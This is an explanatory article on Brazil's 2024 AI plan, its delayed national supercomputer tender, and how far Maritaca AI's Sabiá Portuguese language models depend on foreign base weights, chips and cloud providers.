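# Maritaca AI, Brazil's 2024 AI plan and the push for sovereign language models

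## What did Brazil's 2024 AI plan promise on Portuguese models and domestic computing?

Maritaca AI is a Brazilian company that makes large language models (LLMs) for Portuguese. LLMs are the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Rodrigo Nogueira, a language-processing researcher, founded the company in 2022 in Campinas, São Paulo state. Maritaca sells access to its Sabiá models over the internet and runs a chatbot called MariTalk.

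Two years later the federal government took up the same aim on a far larger scale. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, or PBIA) provides for R$23.03 billion of investment between 2024 and 2028, about US$4.4 billion at the exchange rate of August 2026. Much of the plan, including actions on hospital billing, school attendance and the weighing of cattle, has little to do with language models. But the PBIA is Brazil's main statement on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build, run and control the AI it depends on without another country's or company's permission. To pursue that sovereignty, the government promised a language model for Portuguese, one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, and a cloud under public control.

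### How a language model is made, and who can withhold permission

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, usually set at random. Developers gather a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and a shorter round of training on example answers turns it into an assistant. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

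Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 6 × N × D for a model with N weights and D tokens of text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, a large but not extreme case, would therefore take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Foreign control can enter this process at six layers. The first is the company, including who owns it and who might buy it. The second is the data and who may lawfully use it. The third is the starting weights. Instead of starting from random weights, many developers take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and continue its pre-training on their own text. The new model inherits much of what the old one learned, along with its licence. The fourth and fifth are the computers used for training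 and for inference, which may belong to the developer or sit in someone else's data centre, at home or abroad. Whoever operates the inference computers can in principle read what users type. The sixth is the chips, which a handful of firms design and even fewer manufacture.

The effects of losing permission differ by layer. If a cloud provider cuts off inference, the service stops that day. If it cuts off training, the current model keeps working and only the next one is at risk. A model's maker can't recall weights that a developer has already downloaded, but it can keep the next version closed. A chip embargo takes effect slowest, since installed machines keep running until they break or become outdated. A model can therefore be entirely Brazilian at one layer and still depend on foreign suppliers at another.

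### From Lula's request to the final version

On 7 March 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Council for Science and Technology, a body of ministers, scientists and business representatives, for the plan. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinated the drafting. The drafters held six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 bilateral meetings, and worked through 38 documents from the council with over 300 proposals. The resulting plan, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), went before the council's plenary on 29 July.

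The final version followed in June 2025. Its English edition, *AI for the Good of All* (2025), by the ministry (MCTI) and its partner CGEE, a centre for strategic studies, keeps the total and the 54 "structuring" actions in five groups. It defines sovereignty as Brazil having its own capabilities along the whole AI production chain, control over data and critical technologies, and "precautions against potential technological curtailment measures". The same passage calls for balancing national interests with mutually beneficial international collaborations, which leaves room for foreign suppliers rather than requiring self-sufficiency.

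### Where the R$23 billion would go

Most of the PBIA's money is business finance. The plan allocates R$13.79 billion, or 60% of the total, to business innovation and R$5.79 billion, or 25%, to infrastructure and AI development. Public services get R$1.76 billion, training R$1.15 billion, a set of quick projects R$435 million, and regulation and governance R$103 million.

According to a breakdown by the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, R$12.72 billion of the plan's funding, or 55%, is credit. Nearly all of that is for two programmes for companies: R$9.1 billion for AI projects in industry and R$2.3 billion for data centres. Both are financed by BNDES, the national development bank, and by the repayable part of the national science and technology fund (FNDCT). This money will be spent only if companies choose to borrow it. Grants from the FNDCT supply another R$5.57 billion and ordinary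 ministry budgets R$2.90 billion, with the rest coming from private firms, state companies and others. The council marked only the R$2.90 billion as a projection that each year's budget had still to confirm.

Five actions make up most of what the plan promised on models and computing. The amounts, sources and deadlines below are as of July 2024, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Action | Amount | Share of total | Source of money | Target |
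|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI supercomputer | R$1.8 billion | 7.8% | FNDCT grants, Petrobras, the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP | Among the top five of the TOP500 list within five years |
| 5. Supercomputer nodes and accelerator chips | R$765 million | 3.3% | FNDCT grants and loans, private firms, international bodies | Two partnerships in 12 months, accelerators in 24, two complete racks in 36 |
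| 8. National AI software stack | R$292.5 million | 1.3% | FNDCT grants, private firms | A complete stack in 12 months |
| 9. National data and a Portuguese LLM | R$1.1 billion | 4.8% | FNDCT grants and loans, private firms | More curated Brazilian datasets; a robust LLM for Portuguese in 12 months |
| 27. Sovereign cloud | R$1 billion | 4.3% | State companies Serpro and Dataprev | Classified data moved to a government cloud by 2027 |

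Together they come to R$4.96 billion, a little over a fifth of the PBIA. The language model, which drew the comparison with companies like Maritaca, accounts for less than a twentieth, and that money has to pay for collecting and cleaning data as well as training.

The target for the model is also loose. The council did not specify a size or test score, or define "robust". More important for sovereignty, Action 9 sets firm terms for the data layer but does not require the model to be trained from scratch. A team could meet the target as written by continuing to pre-train a foreign open-weight model on Brazilian text.

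The software stack consists of the programs between the chips and the application. It is meant to keep a country from depending on one supplier's tools to run machines it owns. Twelve months was very little time to build a complete national stack. In 2025 MCTI and CGEE described a more modest aim, a stack that would work with existing free software.

Action 27 covers where the state stores and processes its data. The PBIA defines a sovereign cloud as one run only by public agencies or public companies, which excludes foreign operators but not foreign servers or software. The table assigns the action's entire R$1 billion to Serpro, the federal data-processing company, and Dataprev, its counterpart for social security, but the plan's overall list of sources shows only R$430 million from state companies. Presumably part of the money is listed under another heading, such as the budgets of ministries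 that buy the service.

Anyone who wants to hold the government to these figures has to go back to the 2024 proposal. Annex 2 of the final version keeps the action numbers and the words "Top 5 Worldwide" but gives no amount or deadline for any action, even though, according to the main text, each action comes with measurable objectives and defined dates. When the final version came out, the twelve months for the language model, counted from the July 2024 meeting, had about a month left. Some of the amounts survive elsewhere. In an April 2025 table on gov.br, the government still put the supercomputer at R$1.8 billion, but now charged all of it to FNDCT grants, with nothing from Petrobras or FAPESP.

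### What became of the supercomputer

The government originally planned to upgrade Santos Dumont, the supercomputer at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) in Petrópolis, Rio de Janeiro state. Two years later, Lula instead planned to buy two machines, one American and one Chinese, for about R$2 billion, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (12 August 2026).

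He announced the package on 20 August in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. According to *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026), published that day by the state news agency, a science park there will house a new supercomputer costing just over R$1 billion, which the government will buy by public tender with FNDCT money. The other large item is a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro. Lusa's *Brazil* (2026), a wire report that draws on the government's press release, puts the centre's cost at R$1.276 billion over five years and lists its partners as the national research network and two Chinese firms, Huawei and iFlytek. According to CDO Magazine, the centre's main purpose is to develop large language models, some general and some for particular sectors.

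Press reports give different totals for the package. Lusa reports R$2.2 billion, while Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives R$2.5 billion. The two computing projects alone come to a little under R$2.3 billion, so the lower figure probably counts only those. Lula also announced a "Brazilian Cloud", a public-private partnership for storing and processing data. It differs from the sovereign cloud of Action 27, from which the drafters had excluded private management.

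The target ranking changed along with the site. Lula's stated aim was now a place among the world's top ten for AI processing, as LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) and others reported, with an expected speed of 7,200 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). The old top-five target and the new top-ten one measure different things. The TOP500 list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the high precision that physics and climate simulations need. AI training needs only 16 bits or fewer, and the same chip is many times faster at that precision. A petaflop count without a stated precision therefore can't be compared with TOP500 figures.

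A machine could win the contract and meet every mandatory purchase term yet have no chance of the top-five ranking that the government promised in 2024. The formal buyer is FACC, a foundation that handles contracts for the LNCC. Its *Termo de Referência* requires accelerators that support 16-bit arithmetic but lists 64-bit support only as desirable. Bidders must prove their speed on MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests. FACC sets no minimum score and compares each result with the best one. The whole machine may draw at most 3 megawatts. At 7,200 petaflops, that means 2.4 petaflops per kilowatt, which current hardware reaches only at low precision.

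The new machine could still be very useful. If the 7,200 petaflops refer to the precision used in training, and the machine sustains 40% of its peak, a fairly typical rate, it could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example in about 25 days with no other users. At the same rate, the whole national network of academic supercomputers, which MCTI and CGEE put at 6.2 petaflops, would need about 80 years. This comparison overstates the new machine's advantage, since the older ones are probably rated in 64-bit arithmetic, but the existing network would be inadequate for a model of that size after any plausible correction.

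No supplier has the contract yet. FACC moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November 2026, after the presidential run-off. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, found no evidence of an electoral motive and pointed to large changes in the rules. On 29 October FACC cancelled the November session and set no new date. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, bidders get another 35 working days once FACC republishes the terms, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027.

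The government had spoken of starting operations in late 2027. FACC prefers delivery within 360 days and allows up to 520. Even if a contract were signed in January 2027, the machine would reach Macaíba in early 2028 on the preferred schedule, or around the middle of that year on the longest one allowed, and would still have to go through acceptance tests. The estimated price is R$959 million, a little over half of what the PBIA set aside for Action 1. The first of three equal payments is due at signature, so no supplier could have been paid by early November.

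### Imported chips

FACC justifies the purchase by citing the danger of depending on foreign computing, and some of its conditions address that danger. Every model trained on the machine must be exportable in an open format and able to run on equipment outside the supplier's range, and bidders who cannot show this are disqualified. The software that operates the machine comes with a perpetual licence. The supplier must train 40 engineers for at least 320 hours, provide 1,200 hours a year of mentoring by senior researchers, and help build the national software stack. If the supplier honours these terms, Brazil would have people who can run the machine and models it can move to other equipment.

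CDO Magazine reported that government officials, speaking anonymously, expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win the tender. The partners in Rio are Chinese. Having two rival suppliers is safer than having one, since a single government could not block both, but Brazil would still need a foreign firm's consent for each new generation of hardware.

FACC has tried to favour local industry in how it scores bids. The first version gave 70% of the marks to technical quality and 30% to price. A correction kept the 70%, cut price to 10% and gave 20% to national production, so in principle full marks for production outweigh any discount a rival can offer. To earn the production marks, a bidder must show that its servers follow Brazil's Basic Production Process, a list of manufacturing steps that a firm carries out in the country. As Queiroz points out, this can bring assembly work to Brazil while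 foreign companies still design and control the accelerators.

Before the machine arrives, the supplier must lend computing power equal to at least 5% of the machine's capacity so that work on strategic language models can begin early. The correction lets the supplier provide this remotely, from a commercial cloud or its own facilities, and Queiroz found no clear requirement that the computers be in Brazil. The project's first models could therefore be trained abroad, although it is meant to end dependence on foreign computing.

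The PBIA addressed the chip problem in Action 5. Its accelerators were due in July 2026, counting from July 2024. A month later, Lula was still announcing the development of chips on an open architecture, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026).

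## How Brazilian are Maritaca AI's models?

The government's supercomputer still has no supplier, but Maritaca has been releasing Sabiá models since 2023. It makes each generation by further training another group's model on Portuguese text. The company's own contribution is Brazilian, and it is substantial on the subject of Brazilian law. The chips are American, though, and Maritaca doesn't say whose weights it started from for its recent models.

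### From Sabiá-1 to Sabiá-3

Sabiá-1 (2023) was built on GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and LLaMA, from Meta, according to *Introducing Bode* (2024), a paper on another Portuguese model. For the smaller LLaMA-based version, Maritaca AI trained Meta's 7-billion-weight model on another 10 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, about 1% of the amount Meta had used, according to the company's *Sabiá-7B*. Maritaca AI reported that the model's score on Poeta, a collection of 14 Portuguese datasets, rose from 33.0 to 48.5. Meta's next version scored 43.7. Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023), in *Sabiá*, found the largest gains on Brazilian university entrance exams.

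Sabiá-2 followed in March 2024. Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sabiá-2* that the model's best version matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on 23 of 64 exams, at a tenth of the price per token. The model was weak at mathematics and coding.

Later that year, Maritaca's Sabiá-3 came close to the leading models on Brazilian exams. In *Sabiá-3 Technical Report*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested it on 93 exams held after its training data ended in mid-2023. It averaged 79.0%, against 80.8% for GPT-4o and 76.9% for the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. It lagged far behind the leading models in general skills. On an English test of following instructions, it scored below a Llama model with only 8 billion weights. On tasks that needed several rounds of commands to other software, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

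### How Maritaca trained Sabiá-4

Maritaca launched a preview of Sabiá-4 on 19 January 2026, two weeks after the smaller Sabiazinho-4, according to the dates on its *Blog da Maritaca*. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of training. Seven of the report's nine authors work at Maritaca and two at Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal-information company.

The first stage, continued pre-training, uses a large Portuguese corpus and a corpus of Brazilian law. Software filters out poor documents, scores the rest for relevance and rewrites some of them. In *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI*, Nogueira explains why rewriting helps. A model processes text from left to right, so if a document gives an answer before the reasoning, the model can only learn to guess the answer. Putting the reasoning first lets the model use it to predict the answer.

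Training on naturally long documents then extends the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in Sabiá-3. The longer context matters for court files and contracts.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The examples cover chat, code, legal work, instruction following and function calling, in which a model issues commands to other software. Some answers come from professionals Maritaca hires, according to Nogueira. For others, several strong models answer the same request, and Maritaca keeps only the parts on which they agree.

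Preference alignment then adjusts the model's style, attention to nuance and adherence to a requested format. Laitz and colleagues don't name the algorithm. In his later account of Maritaca's methods, Nogueira describes a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one request and a judge model scores each against a checklist. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

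### What the tests found

The same team ran the evaluation, which covers six categories: conversation, Brazilian law, long documents, instruction following, exams and agentic tasks (which require using tools). The long-document tests compared Sabiá models only with each other. The other five categories produced seven scores, shown here alongside those of two leading closed models at high reasoning effort and three open-weight models. The costs, from Maritaca AI's paper *Sabiá-4*, are for running all seven tests.

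| Test | Sabiá-4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal laws (%) | 97.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 59.1 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| Lawyer's drafting (0–10) | 7.49 | 8.73 | 8.90 | 6.62 | 6.33 | 6.40 |
| Judge's drafting (0–10) | 5.08 | 6.99 | 7.48 | 4.49 | 4.52 | 4.88 |
| 13 multiple-choice exams (%) | 86.6 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
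| Agentic tasks (%) | 72.2 | 85.7 | 90.1 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 40.5 |
| Instructions over three turns (%) | 82.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Conversation, win rate against GPT-4o (%) | 53.8 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Cost of the tests (R$) | 80.49 | 752.41 | 804.07 | 516.52 | 44.36 | 49.22 |

The agentic score combines four tests: buying football tickets, making bank payments and two kinds of web search. For tickets and payments, the team reported the chance of succeeding three times in a row, estimated by cubing the success rate on a single attempt. A model that succeeds 90% of the time therefore scores about 73%.

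Sabiá-4 comes first only on the federal law test, in which a model must match a passage to the law it comes from, or a law to the right passage. The legal corpus presumably contains most of those laws, so the score mainly shows that Sabiá-4 has memorized them. Drafting is closer to the daily work of lawyers and judges, and there Gemini leads by 1.4 and 2.4 points out of ten. Sabiá-4 beats all three open-weight models on every legal test and on the exams, but loses to all three in conversation.

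Whether Sabiá-4 is cheaper also depends on the rival. Running the tests on it cost about a tenth as much as on GPT-5.2 or Gemini. Qwen and DeepSeek cost a little over half as much as Sabiá-4, so a buyer who chooses Sabiá-4 over those two is paying extra for its knowledge of Brazil.

Maritaca has since released Sabiá 4 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. In *Sabiá 4 Thinking*, the company reports that the model averaged 90.8% over eleven tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, all at medium effort, scored between 92.4% and 92.8%. It also reports that the tests cost R$206 to run on its own model and from R$281 to R$590 on the others, converted at a June 2026 exchange rate.

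The average combines four tests that Maritaca labels internal with seven public ones. Maritaca's model ties with GPT-5.4 for first place on the internal tests, at 90.0%, but comes last on the public ones, where it averages 91.2% and the others score between 94.0% and 94.5%. Three of the internal tests are legal, so its stronger ranking there may partly reflect real expertise. But Nogueira himself says that developing models against the same tests produces some overfitting, meaning that scores rise more than the underlying ability. Maritaca keeps writing new tests to counter this. An outside evaluation on unseen legal work would be better evidence than any of these figures.

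By November 2026 the company was also selling a model called S5, with a one-million-token context and an input price one-tenth of Sabiá-4's. Maritaca AI's product page, *Intelligence that speaks your language*, lists no test scores or base model for S5.

### The company and its data

The legal entity behind the models is Maritaca Inteligência Artificial Ltda., a Brazilian limited company, according to Maritaca AI's *Privacy Policy*. The company's profile, *AI with Brazilian identity*, doesn't name its owners or investors, so it doesn't show who could sell the company or whether any foreign investor has a say in it.

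Maritaca has expertise in Portuguese data. The publications listed in its *Contributing to AI research* include methods that produced a corpus of 120 billion Portuguese tokens from Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive of the web. Laitz and colleagues describe the types of text used to train Sabiá-4, but not the individual sources or the rights to use them.

Language models produce some of the training material by rewriting documents and supplying example answers, and they also judge the results. Nogueira doesn't name the "strong models" whose answers go into fine-tuning. OpenAI models judged three of the eleven tests of Sabiá 4 Thinking. So Maritaca also relies on foreign models to measure its progress, and may use them to train its own models.

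### The starting weights

The base model is the least Brazilian and least documented part of a Sabiá model. Laitz and colleagues describe it only as "a general-purpose base model". Nogueira says that Maritaca starts with open weights from another group, and that its small and large experiments sometimes start from different model families. He discusses the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models as examples, but doesn't say that any Sabiá model comes from them.

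His worked example is training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 500 billion tokens. It gives a sense of how much of a model is inherited. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens, so if Maritaca continued from that model, its own text would make up about 1.5% of the finished model's pre-training data. A small share can still have a large effect, as Sabiá-1 showed. Anyone could compare Sabiá-1's scores before and after Maritaca's training, but without knowing Sabiá-4's base model, outsiders can't tell how much of its performance Maritaca added.

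Customers also cannot check the base model's licence, which matters because Sabiá-7B inherited LLaMA-1's terms, which allowed research use only. Secrecy about a base model can also be embarrassing. In June 2026 the city of Rio de Janeiro launched an open model, Rio 3.5 Open, and a Shanghai laboratory, Nex-AGI, objected that the model was based on its own Nex N2 Pro. Gonçalves (2026) reported in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* that the city admitted an error. Maritaca is in a better position because it says openly that it builds on other people's weights, but it gives Brazilians no way to tell which foreign supplier they depend on.

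### Google's chips

Laitz and colleagues trained Sabiá-4 on TPUs, accelerators that the American company Google designs and rents out through its cloud. They don't say which country the machines were in. For reinforcement learning, Maritaca also uses GPUs, the more common type of accelerator. The examples Nogueira gives are made by Nvidia, which is also American.

Maritaca chose Google's TPUs for their flexibility. Before the final training run of each generation, it does about 500 small runs and about ten medium ones, and Google lets it start a large cluster, pay by the second and shut it down. By default, Maritaca pre-trains on machines that cost half the normal price because Google can reclaim them at any time. It therefore saves its progress every 30 to 60 minutes and resumes when machines are available again.

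This protects Maritaca against an interruption, but not against losing its account. If Google refused to serve it, the company would have to move its pre-training to GPUs. Nogueira's comparison suggests that it could, since GPUs offer more computing per dollar and have better-maintained software. However, renting hundreds of them at short notice, without a long contract, would be difficult. Losing Google would delay the next model, perhaps by months, but Maritaca could probably still train it. The company would find it much harder to survive losing access to all American chips.

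### Inference in São Paulo

Maritaca has gone furthest towards local control in inference. Since 2026, any customer has been able to have all processing done in Brazil by adding "br-sp" to the model's name. This previously required a special contract. According to Maritaca AI's *Inference 100% in Brazil*, the option costs 30% more, or R$6.50 per million input tokens for Sabiá-4 instead of R$5.00. The company aims it at hospitals, courts and others whose data can't leave the country. The standard service doesn't guarantee that processing takes place in Brazil.

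Maritaca describes the computers in this offer as "infrastructure in Brazil (São Paulo region)" but doesn't name their owner. "Region" is the cloud industry's word for a group of data centres, and several American providers have one in São Paulo. Nogueira says that Maritaca serves its customers from GPUs under long contracts, which suggests that it rents them. If the owner is American, the data stays in Brazil but is still subject to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can demand data that an American provider holds abroad. A customer who needs sovereignty, and not just local storage, would need to know who owns the computers before paying the extra 30%.

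Maritaca's privacy policy refers to on-premise versions of Sabiá, which customers run on their own machines. A court with its own servers could keep using such a model even if every cloud provider stopped serving Maritaca, provided the court's contract allowed it.

### Is it reasonable to build on someone else's model?

For a company of Maritaca's size, the economic case for adapting an open-weight model is very strong. Nogueira estimates that computing for a whole generation of models, including tests and failed ideas, costs about US$1.4 million at GPU rental prices. The largest training run accounts for about a fifth of that. His broader estimates in *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch* imply that adapting an open-weight model costs roughly US$1.5 million to US$20 million, while training a frontier model from scratch costs more than US$100 million. Because the company doesn't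 have to pay to teach the model grammar and arithmetic, it can spend that money on training it in Brazilian law.

When a model is adapted, new training can overwrite old knowledge. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this becomes less of a problem as specialised models grow and learn more efficiently. The Sabiá-4 results fit that finding only loosely, since they show excellent legal recall but middling conversation.

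The main objection to Maritaca's method is that it depends on other developers to release the next base model. Nogueira, who wants public money for training from scratch, raises this objection even though Maritaca is his own company. He points out that Mistral, Meta's Llama, Qwen and Yi no longer publish their best models openly, and treats DeepSeek V4 as the exception. He expects developers to eventually stop releasing leading open-weight models.

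The supply has grown since he wrote. In October 2026 the American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, which it says performs about as well as a leading Chinese rival, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Startup de IA apoiada por Nvidia e governo Trump lança modelo* (2026). Nvidia has invested US$800 million in the company, and the Trump administration supports it. Maritaca may now have a choice between American and Chinese weights, which would make a sudden cut-off less likely. If both sources closed, Maritaca would have to adapt old weights, and its models would fall further behind the frontier with each generation.

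## Who cited Maritaca AI as proof of national capacity?

Official bodies named Maritaca as one of Brazil's AI companies in the first version of the PBIA and again at a Senate hearing in 2025. Both mentions are very brief, and neither presents the company as proof that Brazil can build its own AI. The strongest official praise went to WideLabs, a competitor that, like Maritaca, had adapted someone else's model.

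### The list of company projects

The proposal before the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia at its meeting on 29 July 2024 included 16 examples of companies applying or developing AI. One was MariTalk, which the drafters described as a chatbot in Portuguese and Spanish for Latin America. The next was BERTimbau, an older Portuguese model from the company NeuralMind that Nogueira had worked on before founding Maritaca. The drafters called BERTimbau the leading Portuguese model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

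The list shows that the drafters knew about Maritaca and thought its chatbot worth mentioning, but not that they had tested it. They can't have chosen the projects for their independence from foreign suppliers. Four of the 16 involve OpenAI, including one that brought ChatGPT to poor neighbourhoods of Rio de Janeiro, and a fifth belongs to the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Four more are tools at two state-owned banks, for tasks such as spotting fraud and sorting customer feedback.

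The list follows a slide on Brazil's opportunities in AI, one of which is that companies of different sizes already use and develop it. The 16 projects adequately support that modest point. The proposal connects Portuguese language models with sovereignty only in its goals, as something the plan would develop.

The final version, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), omits the list and mentions neither Maritaca nor WideLabs. This was probably an editorial choice, not a judgement on either company. The 2024 proposal also named the firms behind projects financed by Finep, the federal innovation agency, such as Intelivix for a legal analysis tool and Take Blip for business chatbots. The final version includes both projects without naming the firms.

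The final version's programme for developing "national companies supplying foundational AI models" is a better guide to the ministry's view. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. Two years after Sabiá-1, the ministry still treated Brazilian suppliers of such models as something to build up.

### WideLabs and "genuinely Brazilian" AI

WideLabs had two projects on the July list, a platform to ease child adoption and a tool for legal work. Its language model, Amazônia IA, was not on the list, although the company launched it at the national science conference around the same time. Luciana Santos, the science minister, called the model the first product of "genuinely Brazilian" AI.

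In August 2024 Nogueira publicly questioned the model's origins. Folha de S.Paulo found that WideLabs had adapted an existing model, which it didn't name. WideLabs replied that it had never claimed otherwise and that training from scratch made no business sense.

Nogueira was right to ask, even though he was questioning a competitor and his own company adapts other people's models for much the same economic reason. When a minister calls a model genuinely Brazilian, the public has reason to think Brazilians made all of it, and here they hadn't. If WideLabs never said it had trained the model from scratch, the mistake was the minister's, and it could have been prevented by asking about the starting weights, a question that now also applies to Sabiá-4.

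Santos continued to promote WideLabs after the dispute. On 4 September she told the Senate's science committee that a national company was already developing a language model in Portuguese, and named WideLabs. The transcript, Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2024), does not mention Maritaca, which had released two generations of Sabiá by then. Santos's claim was narrower this time, because she called the company national but not the model. She also said that Brazil should develop its own solutions instead of buying them abroad, and acknowledged that Brazilians had not developed most of the AI applications in the plan's 31 quick projects.

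Trade press has repeated a similar claim about Amazônia IA. According to BNamericas' *The AI company building large models for LatAm governments*, it is considered Brazil's first large language model "natively in Portuguese". This claim is hard to support under any meaning of "natively". Amazônia IA wasn't trained from scratch, and if adapting an existing model counts, Sabiá-1 came out a year earlier.

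WideLabs has a stronger claim than Maritaca to training in Brazil. Oracle's press release *El LLM de WideLabs graba, interpreta y organiza los recuerdos de pacientes* (2024) announced that WideLabs had chosen the American company's cloud service to train and refine its language model, and presented the use of Oracle's São Paulo region as a matter of AI sovereignty. Using that region keeps the work in Brazil but leaves an American company in control of the computers.

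| Layer | Maritaca (Sabiá-4) | WideLabs (Amazônia IA) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Brazilian | Brazilian |
| Starting weights | Open weights from another group, not named | An existing model, not named |
| Training computers | Google's cloud, country not stated | Oracle's cloud, São Paulo |
| Chips | Google's TPUs, with GPUs for some stages | Nvidia technology |

The comparison is rough because the two models are more than a year apart. But the location of the computers is the only difference here that could justify calling one company's model genuinely Brazilian and not the other's.

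### Mentions in 2025

Marconi Viana, a manager at the development bank BNDES, named Maritaca at a Senate hearing on the PBIA on 22 October 2025. He divided the AI industry into four groups: foundation models, hardware, applications and data infrastructure. He put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the first group, along with "national models" under development, giving Maritaca and Amazônia as examples. The remark is in the transcript, Senado Federal's *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025).

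This is closer to a statement about national capacity than the 2024 list is, because Viana put Maritaca in the same category as the leading American developers. But he was only giving examples, and he didn't compare the models' quality or discuss who had trained the weights they started from.

Viana said that BNDES could do more for applications and infrastructure than for the other two groups because it works mostly through loans, though it was also exploring investing in shares. From January 2023 to October 2025, the bank approved 14 AI-related operations: R$713 million for developers and applications, R$552 million for hardware and R$200 million for data centres. He didn't say how much of the R$713 million, if any, had gone to companies that make language models.

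Other speakers at the hearing talked about sovereignty without mentioning Maritaca. Márcia Pereira of the LNCC argued that a national language model running on a computer in Brazil would keep both data and money in the country. Her example was Carcará, an assistant that the laboratory runs on its own Santos Dumont supercomputer without storing personal data. Carcará is a better example than Sabiá of local control over inference, because a public laboratory operates the machine. But she didn't say whose model Carcará uses, so it may depend on foreign weights too.

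Caetano Penna, a director of CGEE, based his account of Brazil's strengths on its research. The country ranks 15th in the world for scientific papers on AI and produces almost half of Latin America's. He was less positive about turning research into products, since none of the 25 largest holders of AI patents is Brazilian-owned. Patent counts are a poor measure of companies like Maritaca because Brazilian law doesn't allow patents on computer programs as such. But Penna's use of them does show that officials had evidence other than Maritaca in mind when they discussed national capacity.

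WideLabs made the most explicit claim to be proof of national capacity. Beck's presentation to the Chamber of Deputies committee on Brazil's AI bill, *Soberania Tecnológica e o Futuro da IA no Brasil*, called the company "living proof" that Brazil has the talent to play a leading role in AI. He also told the deputies that WideLabs had trained Amazônia IA on Brazilian territory. Both statements can be true of an adapted model, but a deputy who hadn't followed the 2024 dispute could easily have taken the second to mean that the company had trained it from scratch.

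On its website, Maritaca AI describes itself more modestly, as a Brazilian company that develops AI specialised in particular fields and languages. The council similarly described MariTalk by the languages it works in, while Viana's remark was about nationality. Neither said that Maritaca's models made Brazil less dependent on foreign suppliers, and neither mentioned cost, although a low price is one of the company's main selling points. Researchers have cited Sabiá for technical reasons, as in *Introducing Bode*.

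### Does a good Portuguese model show that Brazil can build its own AI?

Sabiá-4 is a good model for many Brazilian uses, but getting from there to proof of national capacity would take several more steps, even if officials had made the argument explicitly.

Citing Maritaca as proof of national capacity also requires showing that Maritaca made the model good. This is clear for the LLaMA-based Sabiá-1 but not for Sabiá-4, whose base model is unknown. Maritaca's legal training probably contributed substantially to Sabiá-4's lead on federal law, but the model's general abilities may come mostly from the base model.

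So Brazilians can adapt a foreign model well, and WideLabs also sells an adapted model, which suggests that the skill isn't confined to one team. Training a model from scratch involves much of the same work, since both jobs require people who can clean data, run hundreds of accelerators at once, recover from failures and design tests.

The main difference is scale. By the 6 × N × D rule, Maritaca needed about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train Meta's 7-billion-weight model on another 10 billion tokens. Training the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take 15,000 times as many. Maritaca's training runs are probably much larger now than in 2023, but its computing budget for a whole generation of models is still less than 2% of Nogueira's lowest estimate for a frontier model.

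A Brazilian team could almost certainly train a small model from scratch. A model with one billion weights, trained on a corpus of 120 billion Portuguese tokens like the one Maritaca's researchers helped produce, would take about 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than twice the computing used to adapt Meta's model in 2023. The result would be Brazilian from the start, but much weaker than the models people already use. A convincing demonstration of national capacity would require a model that is trained from scratch and good enough for a court or hospital to choose it.

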